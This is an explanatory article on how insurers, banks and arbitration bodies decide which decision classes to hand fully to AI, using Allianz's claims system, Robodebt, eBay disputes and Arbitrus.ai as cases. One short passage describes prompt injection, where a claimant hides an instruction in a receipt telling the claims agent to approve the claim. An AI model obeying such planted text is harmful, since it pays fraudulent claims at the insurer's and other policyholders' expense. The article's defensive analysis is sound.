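# How deployers choose which classes of decisions to hand fully to AI

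## What it means to hand a class of decisions to AI

Insurers, banks and dispute resolution bodies use AI systems to settle claims, stop suspicious payments and prepare rulings. Each must choose in advance which decisions a system may make alone and which a person must make. One German pet insurer processed 49.7% of its claims fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles commercial and construction disputes that rest on documents alone, and a human arbitrator edits and issues every award.

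The arbitration software arguably does the harder work. It sorts the evidence, analyses the key issues and drafts a proposed award, whereas the pet insurer's system mostly reads invoices and compares them with policy data. But the proposed award binds no one until a person adopts it, while the insurer's system can pay a pet owner before any employee has opened the file. The insurer's arrangement is *full delegation*, in which the system's output takes effect without a person first deciding the individual case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a delegate as an AI agent that takes an action without the human reviewing its choice.

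Even under full delegation, people choose the system, set its limits and handle complaints. Whether a decision is fully delegated depends on when a person steps in. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes this view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). To count, a person's involvement has to come before the decision reaches the individual, so designing the system or spot-checking some of its outputs is not enough.

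The *deployer* is the organisation that chooses which decisions to hand over. It uses an AI system in its own decisions, whether or not it built the system. EU law uses the word in much the same sense, and the European Commission's *Article 3* distinguishes the deployer from the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. An insurer that buys claims software from a provider still decides which claims the software may settle on its own.

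### Where the person stands

A *human in the loop* must decide or approve each case before the outcome takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) test for this by asking whether the process could produce a decision without the person. If it couldn't, the person is in the loop. If it could, and the person could only stop or change the decision, the person is "on the loop", a supervisor. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At one step, the computer acts if the human approves; at the next, it acts unless the human objects within a short time. The two can look alike on a screen, but when an analyst is away from the desk, payments wait under the approval rule and go through under the veto rule. A veto window is therefore full delegation with live supervision.

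In *after-the-fact supervision*, staff examine decisions that have already taken effect, usually a sample or the overall figures, and adjust the system if they find a fault. The German pet insurer makes payouts automatically and has staff regularly check a sample, according to Allianz's *Top questions and answers on responsible use of AI* (2026). Baum and Laux stress that such checks affect the process and future decisions. Staff may find from a sample that the system misreads one vet's invoices, but that alone does not help the customers whose claims it has already misread.

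*Nominal review* is approval by a person who has not really examined the case. By Baum and Laux's test, this person is still in the loop because nothing proceeds without their approval, but Baum and Laux deny that such approval amounts to oversight. The ICO guidance goes further and treats a decision with only token human involvement as solely automated. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requiring approval of every case tends to lead to rubber-stamping when volumes are high. A deployer can therefore end up with something close to full delegation without choosing it.

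Companies use "human in the loop" much more loosely. Allianz applies the phrase to all its AI, to mean that designated people monitor the system and can intervene. The company pays so many pet claims automatically that this can only mean supervision. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told US insurance regulators in August 2026 that "a human is in the loop" is the most consistent answer he gets when he asks insurers about governance. Insurers mostly tell him this in conversation, and he has seen little documentation, according to draft minutes from NAIC (2026), the regulators' association. A draft questionnaire for insurers, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, asks about the human in the loop together with transaction volumes, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

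### Classes, cases and what comes afterwards

A *decision class* is a set of decisions that the deployer's rules treat the same way, such as food spoilage claims under a fixed sum. The *gate* is the rule that determines which classes the deployer hands fully to AI. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) includes a typical gate, under which the agent works alone but a human must approve any payment above a set amount.

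*Escalation* sends an individual case from the system to a person before the outcome takes effect, because of something about that case, such as an unreadable invoice or a low confidence score. Deployers often use the word for gates too. Allianz writes that potential rejections of Australian food spoilage claims are "escalated" to experienced handlers, but this is a gate because every potential rejection goes to a person, however clear-cut. Deployers choose separately what happens after the decision, including sampling, complaints, refunds and *appeals*, in which the affected person asks someone who can change the decision to review it. A deployer may handle gates well and complaints badly, or the other way around.

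Greenwood and colleagues give a reason to distinguish choosing which classes of decisions to hand over from choosing which individual cases to hand over. In their model, the human and the machine have access to different features of a case. Cases that look identical to the human form a category, and she has to treat every case in it the same way. She hands the category over if the machine's expected error across it is smaller than her own, where error is the squared distance between the action taken and the correct one. This can be the right choice for the category as a whole even if she would have done better than the machine on many of the cases in it.

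As an invented example, suppose a class holds 1,000 small claims, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are odd in some way that the gate's wording does not capture. The system gets 9 of the ordinary claims and 20 of the odd ones wrong, 29 in total. Staff get 27 of the ordinary claims and 5 of the odd ones wrong, 32 in total. The totals slightly favour delegating. If the system can recognise the odd claims and escalate them, the errors fall to 14 and staff handle 100 claims instead of 1,000. If it cannot, the deployer has only the gate, which misses the odd claims, and the errors stay at 29, with 20 of them on odd claims. Greenwood and colleagues' model does not allow escalation, since the machine keeps every decision it receives.

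The paper's model can also help deployers choose which system to buy. The most accurate system overall may do worse than another on the classes it will handle. In the paper's example, nobody trusts a flight-booking agent with business trips, so its designer does better to tune it for personal travel, even if it gets worse at business travel. An insurer that keeps large claims with its staff has the same reason to test a system on small claims.

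### One claim, from submission to outcome

Suppose a policyholder claims $300 for food that spoiled in a freezer during a long power cut. The insurer's system processes the claim in several steps, and the insurer could place a gate at any of them.

| Step | What the system works out | A gate that could stand there |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The type of claim and the sum | The system keeps only food spoilage claims under $500 |
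| Documents | Policy number, dates, receipts | A person takes every claim that lacks a receipt |
| Coverage | Whether the policy covers spoilage | A person decides every finding of "not covered" |
| Event | Whether the power failed at that address | A person decides when the records contradict the claimant |
| Fraud check | How suspicious the claim looks | The system may clear a claim, but only a person may block it |
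| Amount | $300, or something less | The system may accept the full sum; a person approves any cut |
| Outcome | Payment or a refusal letter | A person approves each payment, each refusal, or both |

The gate at submission needs only what the claimant typed into the form. A gate on coverage, fraud or amount can be applied only after the system has assessed the claim, so the file an employee receives probably includes a suggested answer. The choice of gate therefore affects what reviewers see as well as how many cases they receive.

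Allianz's Australian system for food spoilage claims follows a similar sequence. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a claim for A$250 that passes through software agents, which check coverage, the weather, signs of fraud and the payout amount. An audit agent then summarises their findings for a human, who makes the payment decision. The steps before the human review take under five minutes. In that account, Allianz does not fully delegate any payout decisions, although software does nearly all the work.

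In the invented claim, suppose the insurer has delegated the whole class of decisions. If the system pays the $300 and a sample check next month turns up an altered receipt, the insurer has to decide whether trying to recover the money is worth the effort. If the system refuses the claim, the policyholder gets a letter and may complain. None of the gates in the table can help once the system has paid or refused. The insurer can still have a person hear the complaint, but complaints are a separate class of decisions, which it could also delegate.

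### What sort of system is deciding

The ICO's *What is ADM?* says that automated decision systems do not have to use AI or complex algorithms. Much of a claims process can run on fixed rules, such as paying a claim if the policy is active, the outage lasted more than four hours and the sum is under $500. Rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee, and they fail the same way every time. If the outage list omits one street, every claim from that street fails, though the fault is easy to trace once somebody looks. The ICO guidance regards a simple rule of this kind, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, as the decision of the human who set it, because the machine only applies it.

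A statistical model uses past cases to estimate, for instance, the probability that an insurance claim is fraudulent, and the insurer picks the score at which the system acts. Any threshold will produce some *false positives*, legitimate claims flagged as fraudulent, and let some frauds through. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but lets more fraud through. Error rates can also gradually rise as customers and fraudsters change their habits, which practitioners call drift.

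A language model agent reads free text, plans a series of steps and uses tools such as a policy database or a payment system. Imsirovic told the regulators that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that a single error by an agent can set off others before a person can intervene. IMDA lists other weaknesses that agents inherit from their underlying models, including hallucination (invented content) and prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read. On the $300 claim, an agent might cite an exclusion that is not in the policy, or a dishonest claimant might hide an instruction in the receipt to approve the claim.

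Any of these systems can make *correlated errors*, which share a cause and affect many cases at once. Human adjusters make mistakes too, but forty of them rarely make the same one at the same time. The cause can also come from outside the deployer, as when a vendor's update changes how a system behaves even though the insurer has changed nothing.

Most agents used in business combine fixed rules with some autonomy, according to IMDA, so one insurance claim may pass through several kinds of software. Imsirovic described agents in insurance as mostly at the pilot stage, but the tools that let them act are spreading fast. He cited a UK AI Security Institute review, done with the Bank of England, of more than 177,000 agent tools built over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%, and the number of servers able to execute payments rose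 from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. He advised matching the level of approval to the action, because looking up information is different from changing someone's coverage or issuing a payment. By that standard, a simple fraud score that can trigger an account freeze deserves more caution than an agent that only drafts letters.

### Who pays for a mistake

If the system wrongly pays the $300, the deployer loses that money and anything it spends trying to recover it. If the system wrongly refuses, the person affected loses $300 and the hours spent complaining, and may have needed the money for that week's food. Third parties can lose as well. Other policyholders may end up covering undetected fraud through their premiums, and a landlord may have to wait for the rent when a bank wrongly blocks a tenant's payment.

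Deployers also pay for every case that a person reviews, including the great majority where nothing was wrong, and customers wait longer for a decision. Allianz reports that its Australian system cut processing time for claims under A$500 from around seven days to less than one.

An insurer's accounts record its own losses and its wage bill, but they record a policyholder's loss only if that policyholder complains, sues or leaves. Until then, wrongly refusing a $300 claim looks like a $300 saving. So the rule for handing claims to AI that is cheapest for the insurer may not have the lowest total cost once policyholders' losses are included.

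### The criteria deployers use

The most familiar criterion is a sum of money, below which the system decides alone. Deployers also sort by case type, for example delegating disputes that turn on documents and keeping those that turn on a witness's credibility. Some let the system make *favourable* decisions, which give people what they asked for, and reserve for staff the *adverse* ones, which refuse, reduce, delay or withdraw it. Others delegate decisions they could undo if the outcome proved wrong, or those where the affected person can get a human to look again. Consent and the law also affect what can be delegated, whichever criterion a deployer uses. For example, the American Arbitration Association uses its AI Arbitrator only when both parties agree to it.

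Research on delegation to AI agents covers some of the same ground. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to hand it over. Criticality, the severity of the consequences of failure, is close to stake size. Verifiability (how easily anyone can check the result) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference) help to separate case types. Reversibility is also on the list. The list omits whether the outcome favours the person affected and whether that person can appeal, perhaps because the framework is mainly about the party that hands over a task and the party that takes it on.

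## Stake size: the case for automating small decisions

A cap on the sum at stake is the easiest rule to write, and the case for it is mostly about cost. Human review costs roughly the same for a $30 claim as for a $3,000 one, but a mistake on the smaller claim costs far less. Below some sum, review therefore costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

### The break-even rule

Call the stake *s*, and assume for now that a wrong decision loses all of it. The machine gets a share *m* of cases wrong when it decides alone. When a person decides, a share *h* still go wrong, and the review costs *c*. A delegated decision therefore costs *sm* in expected errors, while a human decision costs *sh* in errors plus *c*. Delegation is cheaper when

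*s*(*m* − *h*) < *c*

If the machine errs more often than the person, the deployer saves money by delegating every decision with a stake below *c*/(*m* − *h*).

Suppose a staff review costs $40, the software gets 5% of claims wrong and staff get 3% wrong. Delegation then saves money on claims up to a limit of 40/0.02, or $2,000. On a $300 claim, it adds $6 of expected error and saves $40. On a $10,000 claim, it adds $200 to save the same $40. If a better version of the software gets 3.5% wrong, the gap between software and staff shrinks from two percentage points to half a point, and the limit rises to $8,000.

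The limit is thus very sensitive to a small difference between two error rates, which a deployer will seldom know precisely. Suppose an insurer tests the machine and its staff on 1,000 claims each and finds error rates of 3.5% for the machine and 3% for the staff. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about one point in the machine's favour to about two points against it. The limit would be roughly $1,950 at the unfavourable end of that range, and there would be no limit at the favourable end. Such a test gives the insurer little basis for setting its cap at $8,000.

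Some of the rule's simplifications lead deployers to automate too few decisions. Many errors cost only part of the stake, as when an insurer pays $300 for a $250 loss and wastes $50. Staff also spend longer on large claims, so *c* tends to rise with *s*. But the rule's assumption of constant error rates may lead deployers to automate too many decisions.

Large claims tend to be more complicated, and staff may take more care over them, so the machine's disadvantage could grow with the size of the claim. A deployer should therefore measure both error rates on claims near the proposed cap. The deployer should question the human rate as much as the machine's, because a reviewer who mostly accepts the machine's suggestions will repeat most of its errors.

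### When the machine errs no more than staff

If *m* equals *h*, delegation saves $40 whether the claim is for $300 or $3 million. If the machine errs less often than staff, the saving grows with the stake. With error rates of 2% for the machine and 3% for staff, delegating a $50,000 claim saves an expected $500 in errors on top of the $40. The argument for automating small claims then applies even more strongly to large ones, so anyone who wants to keep a cap needs a different justification.

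Uncertainty about error rates supports a cap on the size of claims the machine decides alone only if there is some reason to think it does worse on large claims in particular. On a $200,000 claim, a $40 review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of error by just 0.02 percentage points, and detecting a gap that small would take more than ten million test claims with review and as many without. But the undetected gap could just as easily favour the machine, in which case the review adds errors as well as costs. Insurers often have reason to expect worse results on large claims, because they have few to test on, and those few probably have less in common with one another than small claims for spoiled freezer food do.

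Deployers may also want to avoid rare, very large losses. The break-even rule treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10,000. A small insurer or a family waiting on a fire claim could reasonably disagree. This supports a cap if people are better at preventing the worst mistakes, such as a payment with an extra zero, even if they make as many mistakes overall. If one claim in a hundred exceeds the cap and a careful review costs $400, reviewing those claims adds only $4 to the average cost of a claim.

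### Project Nemo

Project Nemo, Allianz's Australian system for food spoilage claims, went live in July 2025 for claims under A$500. Five of its seven software agents check a claim and summarise the findings. The other two are a planner that starts the work and a cyber agent that handles data security.

In 2025, Allianz reported an 80% cut in processing and settlement time for claims that could previously take four days or more. Its March 2026 account gives a longer previous time of around seven days. Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious when it announced an award for the system in April, describing the system's "potential" to cut average times by around 80%.

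The accounts also differ on who decides. In 2025 Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, said that "payout decisions are never automated". In March 2026 Allianz wrote that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but didn't specify who approves payments. The April announcement leaves two possibilities open. Staff may still approve every payment, which would keep a human in the loop for every claim. Or Allianz may now let the system pay and send only possible refusals to people, which would fully delegate favourable decisions.

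The A$500 cap seems to exclude very few cases. Allianz reports that customers request A$500 or less in 95% of cases, so whether a case qualifies depends almost entirely on its type.

If the 2025 description still holds, Nemo mainly makes human decisions cheaper, which weakens the financial case for removing the human. Suppose a well-prepared summary cuts the cost of a review from $40 to $5. With error rates of 5% and 3%, the break-even limit falls from $2,000 to $250. This assumes that the person still catches errors when working that fast.

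Queues can raise the true cost of a review. Allianz says that simple claims used to wait after a disaster because its teams were busy with complex ones. A two-minute check can hold up a payment for days if nobody is free to do it. An hour of a claims handler's time is also worth more than usual after a storm, because serious claims are waiting for it. If the true cost of a $40 review triples to $120, the limit rises to $6,000. An insurer could in principle raise its cap after storms, although that is also when unusual claims are most likely to cause the system to make mistakes.

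### Small sums and poor claimants

The break-even rule counts every dollar lost equally, but losing $300 hurts some policyholders far more than others. In Australia, for example, the government's Robodebt scheme, which automatically demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, raised debts against 9,149 people whose files marked them as vulnerable, according to The Canberra Times. The average debt was A$1,683, which would fall under the $2,000 limit in the first example above. SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reports that some people went on repayment plans starting at A$5. At A$5 a fortnight, the average early debt of about A$2,250 would take 17 years to repay.

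A deployer can adjust the rule by multiplying the stake by a factor that reflects how badly the loss would hurt. If a dollar lost by the claimant counts five times as much as a dollar of staff costs, and all the errors fall on the claimant, the $2,000 limit drops to $400. But insurers usually don't know which claimants are poor, and asking would be slow and intrusive. It seems more practical to choose a factor for each decision class, with a much higher one for welfare payments than for business travel.

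For decisions that pay people, supporters of automation can fairly reply that poor claimants also suffer most from waiting. Luke Whenman, Allianz Australia's chief claims officer, argues that payouts within hours let customers buy essential supplies. If waiting for a review costs a claimant $20 in borrowing and late fees, the full cost of the review is $60 and the original limit rises to $3,000. Poverty therefore increases the harm from both wrong refusals and delay, so whether it favours delegation depends on how often the system wrongly refuses. This reply doesn't work for debt demands, since nobody benefits from receiving a mistaken one sooner.

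### One fault, many claims

A cap limits the loss on each claim, but not the number of claims that go wrong together. Suppose an insurer delegates 100,000 claims a year at $300 each, worth $30 million in all. In one scenario, each claim has an independent 5% chance of going wrong. In the other, a single fault has a 5% chance of spoiling every claim that year, and otherwise nothing goes wrong.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
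|---|---|---|
| Chance that any given claim goes wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Average yearly loss | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Typical year | About 5,000 wrong decisions | No wrong decisions |
| One-in-twenty bad year | About $1.53 million | $30 million |

The break-even rule uses only averages, so it gives the same limit whether errors are independent or come from a shared fault. The insurer can budget for the loss from independent errors almost to the dollar. If the errors come from a shared fault, it may see several perfect years, conclude that the system is excellent, and then lose the full amount at stake in the decisions it has delegated.

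Even so, having a person review every claim to guard against this would cost $4 million a year at $40 per review, well above the average loss of $1.5 million. Checking 50 claims a week costs about $100,000 a year. A fault that spoils every claim would show up in the first weekly sample, after about 2,000 claims and $600,000. A fault that affects one claim in a hundred has only about a 40% chance of appearing in any one week's sample, but it does far less damage while it lasts. The insurer can also limit how much the system pays or refuses in a week before someone checks the results.

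This is a strong reply if checkers can recognise the fault and someone then stops the system, but neither is certain. If the fault is in the rule the system applies, a checker who compares the output with the rule will find nothing wrong.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to November 2019, had this sort of fault. It did not use machine learning, and the Royal Commission that investigated it described the automation as "a system of business rules" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income, as employers had reported it to the tax office, and divided it evenly among the fortnights of the period under review, often the whole financial year. If the result for a fortnight was higher than the person's benefit allowed, and the person could not explain the difference, the department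 demanded money back.

By law, however, entitlement depended on what people actually earned each fortnight. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Their yearly total would be A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The same mistake could affect anyone with irregular earnings, which are common among people who need benefits.

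The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how Robodebt increased the number of reviews. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. Its trials had shown that only about 40% of people got in touch. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

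The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people, just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) gives slightly different totals, including at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful demands against about 433,000 people, or some A$4,100 each. A cap might have stopped the largest demands, but a great many would have fallen below any cap high enough to be useful.

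Robodebt was the main part of a package of welfare measures that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, A$475 million of it for compensation. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Having a person approve each debt would not necessarily have prevented the errors. The department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff relied on the same income data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. People also make correlated errors if their instructions require them. In the older process, staff investigated before demanding money and could only get through 20,000 files a year. Automation removed both the investigation and the limit on volume.

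The department also had warnings. Government lawyers had questioned averaging in 2014. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, later cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging on everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the business rules in 2017 and accepted that they reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while it helped prepare the original proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

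Sampling alone would not have solved this. The department also needed someone with the authority to question the rule itself, and the willingness to stop when the answer was bad. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions be published so that independent experts could examine them, and that the government consider a body empowered to audit such systems.

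Robodebt is a weaker argument against automating payments than against automating debt collection. An insurer whose system overpays thousands of small claims loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to look for the cause. The Australian government was collecting money from people who often could not show that they did not owe it, so repeated errors in its system looked like savings.

### Claims just below the cap

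Once customers know about a cap, some will change what they claim. Someone who lost $520 of food may ask for $490 to get paid the same day, which does the insurer no harm. Someone who lost $300 may also ask for $490, expecting nobody to check. Inflated claims like this raise the machine's error rate, and the insurer calculated its limit from the old rate. If the machine's rate rises from 5% to 7% while the staff's stays at 3%, the limit falls from $2,000 to $1,000. If the insurer then lowers the cap, customers may simply inflate their claims to just under the new one.

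British data only weakly support this worry. Insurers detected more than 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, 12% more than in 2023, according to their trade body, the ABI. The total value rose only 2%, to £1.16 billion, so the average fell from about £12,900 to £11,800. But £11,800 is not a small claim, and even the 18,700 fraudulent property claims reported by The Independent averaged about £10,100.

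These figures cover only the fraud that insurers caught. Insurers presumably look hardest at expensive claims, so small frauds may be much more common than the data suggest. At the insurer Aviva, home insurance fraud rose 15% in 2025, often through customers inflating otherwise genuine claims. However, Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* also reports that the value of detected motor fraud rose 39%, as Aviva found more high-value exaggeration. None of these figures separate claims just below a cap from the rest, so we can only guess at the size of the effect.

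The cap does at least limit what each dishonest customer can gain. Inflating a $300 claim to $490 yields $190. Reviewing every claim at $40 each would be worthwhile only if more than about one in five were inflated by that much, even if reviewers caught every one. It is cheaper for insurers to apply the cap to a customer's total claims over a year, so that several small claims count as one large one, or to have staff check a random share of small claims. If getting caught costs a customer $2,000 in lost cover and higher premiums, checking one claim in ten creates an expected penalty of $200, slightly more than the $190 gain. Random checks would also help the insurer notice changes in its error rate.

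### Resistance as stakes rise

People may object to machines making important decisions, even when the machines are better at them. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 German students to play a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or a human expert should carry out a service for customers. The students knew the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%, and they earned €4 if the service succeeded. When the service was driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files, 49.3% chose the human, compared with 29.2% for dating, recipes and weather forecasts.

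Those services differ in much more than their stakes. Students might doubt that a self-driving car is better than a chauffeur, even if the instructions say it is. They also rated choosing recipes 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness, so the services meant to be trivial were not very trivial to them.

In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by giving 150 students the same business decision and changing only how much depended on it. The success rates were again 70% for the computer program and 60% for the human, this time a management consultant. When little was at stake, 17.3% chose the consultant, compared with 30.7% when the company's survival was in question. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Among the 99 business students, it was larger (11.5% against 36.2%) and clearly significant.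 But every student earned the same €1 for a success, so the high stakes were hypothetical.

A working paper from the same university, *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024), similarly found that people used a better algorithm less when they risked a loss. However, the paper on the 2023 experiment cites a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which the size of the consequences made no difference to aversion to algorithms. The effect seems plausible, but most of the support here comes from small groups of students at one university.

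It's also unclear that the effect justifies a cap. In the two experiments with detailed results, the students who chose the human lowered both their own chance of success and the imaginary company's. If managers behave the same way, they will keep people in charge of the decisions where a better machine would prevent the most harm. Because the students were playing managers, their choices may be better evidence of why deployers like caps than of how customers react to automated decisions.

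Customers' trust still has some value to a deployer, because people who distrust a decision may complain or leave. Deployers can use the break-even rule to work out how much that value would have to be. On a $50,000 claim, if the machine's error rate is one percentage point lower than the staff's, keeping the decision with a person costs $500 in additional expected errors and $40 for the review. Human involvement would have to be worth more than $540 per claim to justify the cap. An insurer could get some evidence of whether it is worth that much by telling customers both error rates and letting them choose who decides their claim.

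## Case type: which disputes can be decided by machine

Deployers often select decisions for AI more by case type than by a cap on the sum at stake, as Allianz Australia does with food spoilage claims. Dispute resolution bodies rely on case type even more, because disputes over the same sum can differ greatly in difficulty. A $5,000 dispute may depend on whether a payment arrived by a deadline or on which of two builders is lying.

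### What makes a case easy for a machine

"Case type" covers several features, and the most important is probably whether the decision follows a fixed rule or a discretionary standard. The online marketplace eBay has used both. Buyers had 30 days from delivery to open a case under its money-back guarantee, according to Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel's *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (2014), and a computer can check that deadline by comparing two dates. But when car sellers complained about unfair customer reviews, whoever applied eBay's guidelines had to judge whether the buyer had posted the review within "a reasonable amount of time". A machine that applies a rule can go wrong if it has the wrong facts or the rule is badly written. With a standard, it must also decide how much each fact matters, and several answers may be defensible.

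When a case rests on documents, a machine has the same evidence a human arbitrator would have. When it depends on whether a witness is believable, a person in the room can also see hesitation and discomfort. This may help less than it seems to, since psychologists have generally found that people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Losing the chance to ask questions probably matters more, because a good question can bring out a fact that no document contains.

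A system trained on past decisions has many similar cases to draw on when a question is settled. If the question is new, the system has to extrapolate and may give the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Human arbitrators would disagree with one another on a new question, which would at least show that it is open.

Extra parties multiply the possible claims. A dispute between an owner and a contractor involves one pair of parties, but adding three subcontractors makes ten pairs. A mistake about one party's share of the blame also changes what the others owe.

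Cases also differ in whether anyone can check the outcome. Being able to check lets the deployer find out how accurate the machine is, though it doesn't make the machine more accurate. A courier's records can later prove that a ruling about a missing parcel was wrong. For a ruling that a seller's description was misleading, the best available check is whether other arbitrators agree.

All of these features make cases harder for people too, and the break-even rule depends on the gap between the machine's error rate and the staff's. Suppose the machine gets 2% of rule-bound cases wrong and staff get 1% wrong, and that the rates are 20% and 19% on discretionary cases. Human review then prevents one error per 100 cases in both classes. A deployer that keeps discretionary cases for its staff is assuming that discretion raises the machine's error rate more than the staff's, which is plausible but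 which the deployer should measure.

### Features that mostly track low stakes

A deployer that excludes cases with witnesses, new legal questions or many parties also excludes most of its high-value cases, so these limits may add little if it already caps the sum in dispute. Parties usually give up a hearing because the sum is too small to justify one. New legal questions tend to reach a decision when somebody has enough at stake to fight over them, and disputes with many parties tend to involve large projects.

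Whether a decision follows a fixed rule has much less to do with money. A formula can settle a company's tax bill of millions, while a $40 dispute over whether a dress is "nearly new" calls for judgement. How easily a decision can be checked also has little to do with the sum. A deployer can test whether a feature matters apart from the sum at stake by comparing cases of similar value. If the machine does no worse on $1,000 disputes with witness statements than on those without, the statements were only a stand-in for the size of the stake.

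### eBay's 60 million disputes

Writers on online courts often repeat that eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. The figures date back at least to a talk given in Washington on 1 November 2010 by Colin Rule, then director of online dispute resolution at eBay and its payment company PayPal. His slides, *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010), put the caseload at more than 60 million a year, "90% resolved entirely by software".

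The 60 million figure has barely changed since, although the caseload has presumably grown. Del Duca and colleagues gave it as current in 2014, but also wrote that disputes were increasing along with eBay's transactions, which were growing by about 13% a year. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2010 would have become about 98 million by 2014. Rule's *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017) repeats the figure and cites a BBC story from 2015. The figure is best read as an estimate from around 2010 by the person who ran the system.

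The wording has also changed. PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes* reports that 90% of the disputes are handled "without the involvement of a human", but the buyer and seller took part in most of them. Rule describes a process with three stages. Software first helped the person complaining to identify the problem. A buyer worried about a late parcel might learn that delivery from the seller's area took seven days on average, and decide to wait. If there was still a problem, the buyer and seller negotiated through eBay's website. If they couldn't agree, eBay or PayPal decided the case.

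"Resolved" covers all three stages. According to the 2010 slides, most cases were resolved amicably, so software can have imposed an outcome in fewer than half of them. The 90% figure is good evidence that software can help people settle small disputes cheaply, but much weaker evidence that it can judge them.

eBay also treated different types of dispute very differently.

| Dispute | What someone has to decide | Who decides if the parties disagree |
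|---|---|---|
| The buyer hasn't paid | Whether the buyer should get a "strike" | The seller; software counts the strikes |
| The item is missing or not as described | Whether the seller delivered what the listing promised | Mostly eBay staff, as of 2014 |
| A review of a car seller is unfair | Whether the review is inaccurate, late or an attempt at extortion | An outside reviewer |

The process for unpaid items ran without staff and handled tens of millions of disputes a year, so it probably accounts for much of the 90%. A seller reported that a winning bidder hadn't paid, and the buyer had seven days to respond. The seller could end the discussion at any point and give the buyer a strike, and software suspended buyers who collected too many strikes too quickly. The software also granted every buyer's first appeal automatically, without telling buyers that it would. Staff looked only at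 later appeals, which made up about 2% of the total. The process required hardly any judgment from the software, and little money was at stake. The seller could lose only eBay's fee, usually 1–2% of the price, although a suspended buyer lost access to the marketplace.

Buyers' complaints averaged $75 to $100. If the buyer and seller could not settle within three business days, the buyer could ask eBay's customer support staff to decide. By 2015 eBay had automated some of these decisions. *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (ChannelX, 2015) reports eBay's statement that algorithms handled cases meeting specific criteria and followed the same process as its staff. ChannelX thought this reasonable for clear-cut cases, such as a sale with no tracking number, but worried about ambiguous ones.

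eBay used outside firms to handle car sellers' complaints about reviews, because whoever judged a complaint had to understand car repairs as well as the sale. Each complaint cost $130 to file.

eBay also changed disputes to make them easier to decide. Its guarantee covers only the purchase price and postage. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery starts a fire and burns the buyer's family. The buyer can get the price of the phone back through eBay but has to go to court for the rest, so eBay never has to value an injury. Disputes over returns were also common, and eBay responded by having sellers state in the listing how long buyers had to return an item and who paid the postage. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter. Once the listing says who pays, an argument about fairness becomes something a computer can look up.

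### Arbitrus.ai

Arbitrus.ai goes much further, writing reasoned awards in contested commercial cases without a human arbitrator. The start-up Fortuna Arbitration launched it in February 2025. According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025), the company promised to decide cases within 72 hours and to cut the cost of an arbitration from an average of $100,000 to $10,000.

Its makers tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes, as Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren report in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025). A language model wrote a short brief for each side, Arbitrus.ai wrote a ruling, and human researchers graded the ruling on three points:

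- whether it contained an invented fact, case or concept
- whether it answered the questions in dispute
- whether it cited relevant legal authority

The researchers found no inventions, no incomplete rulings and two rulings with poorly chosen authority. With only 100 cases, the true rate of inventions could still be about 3%.

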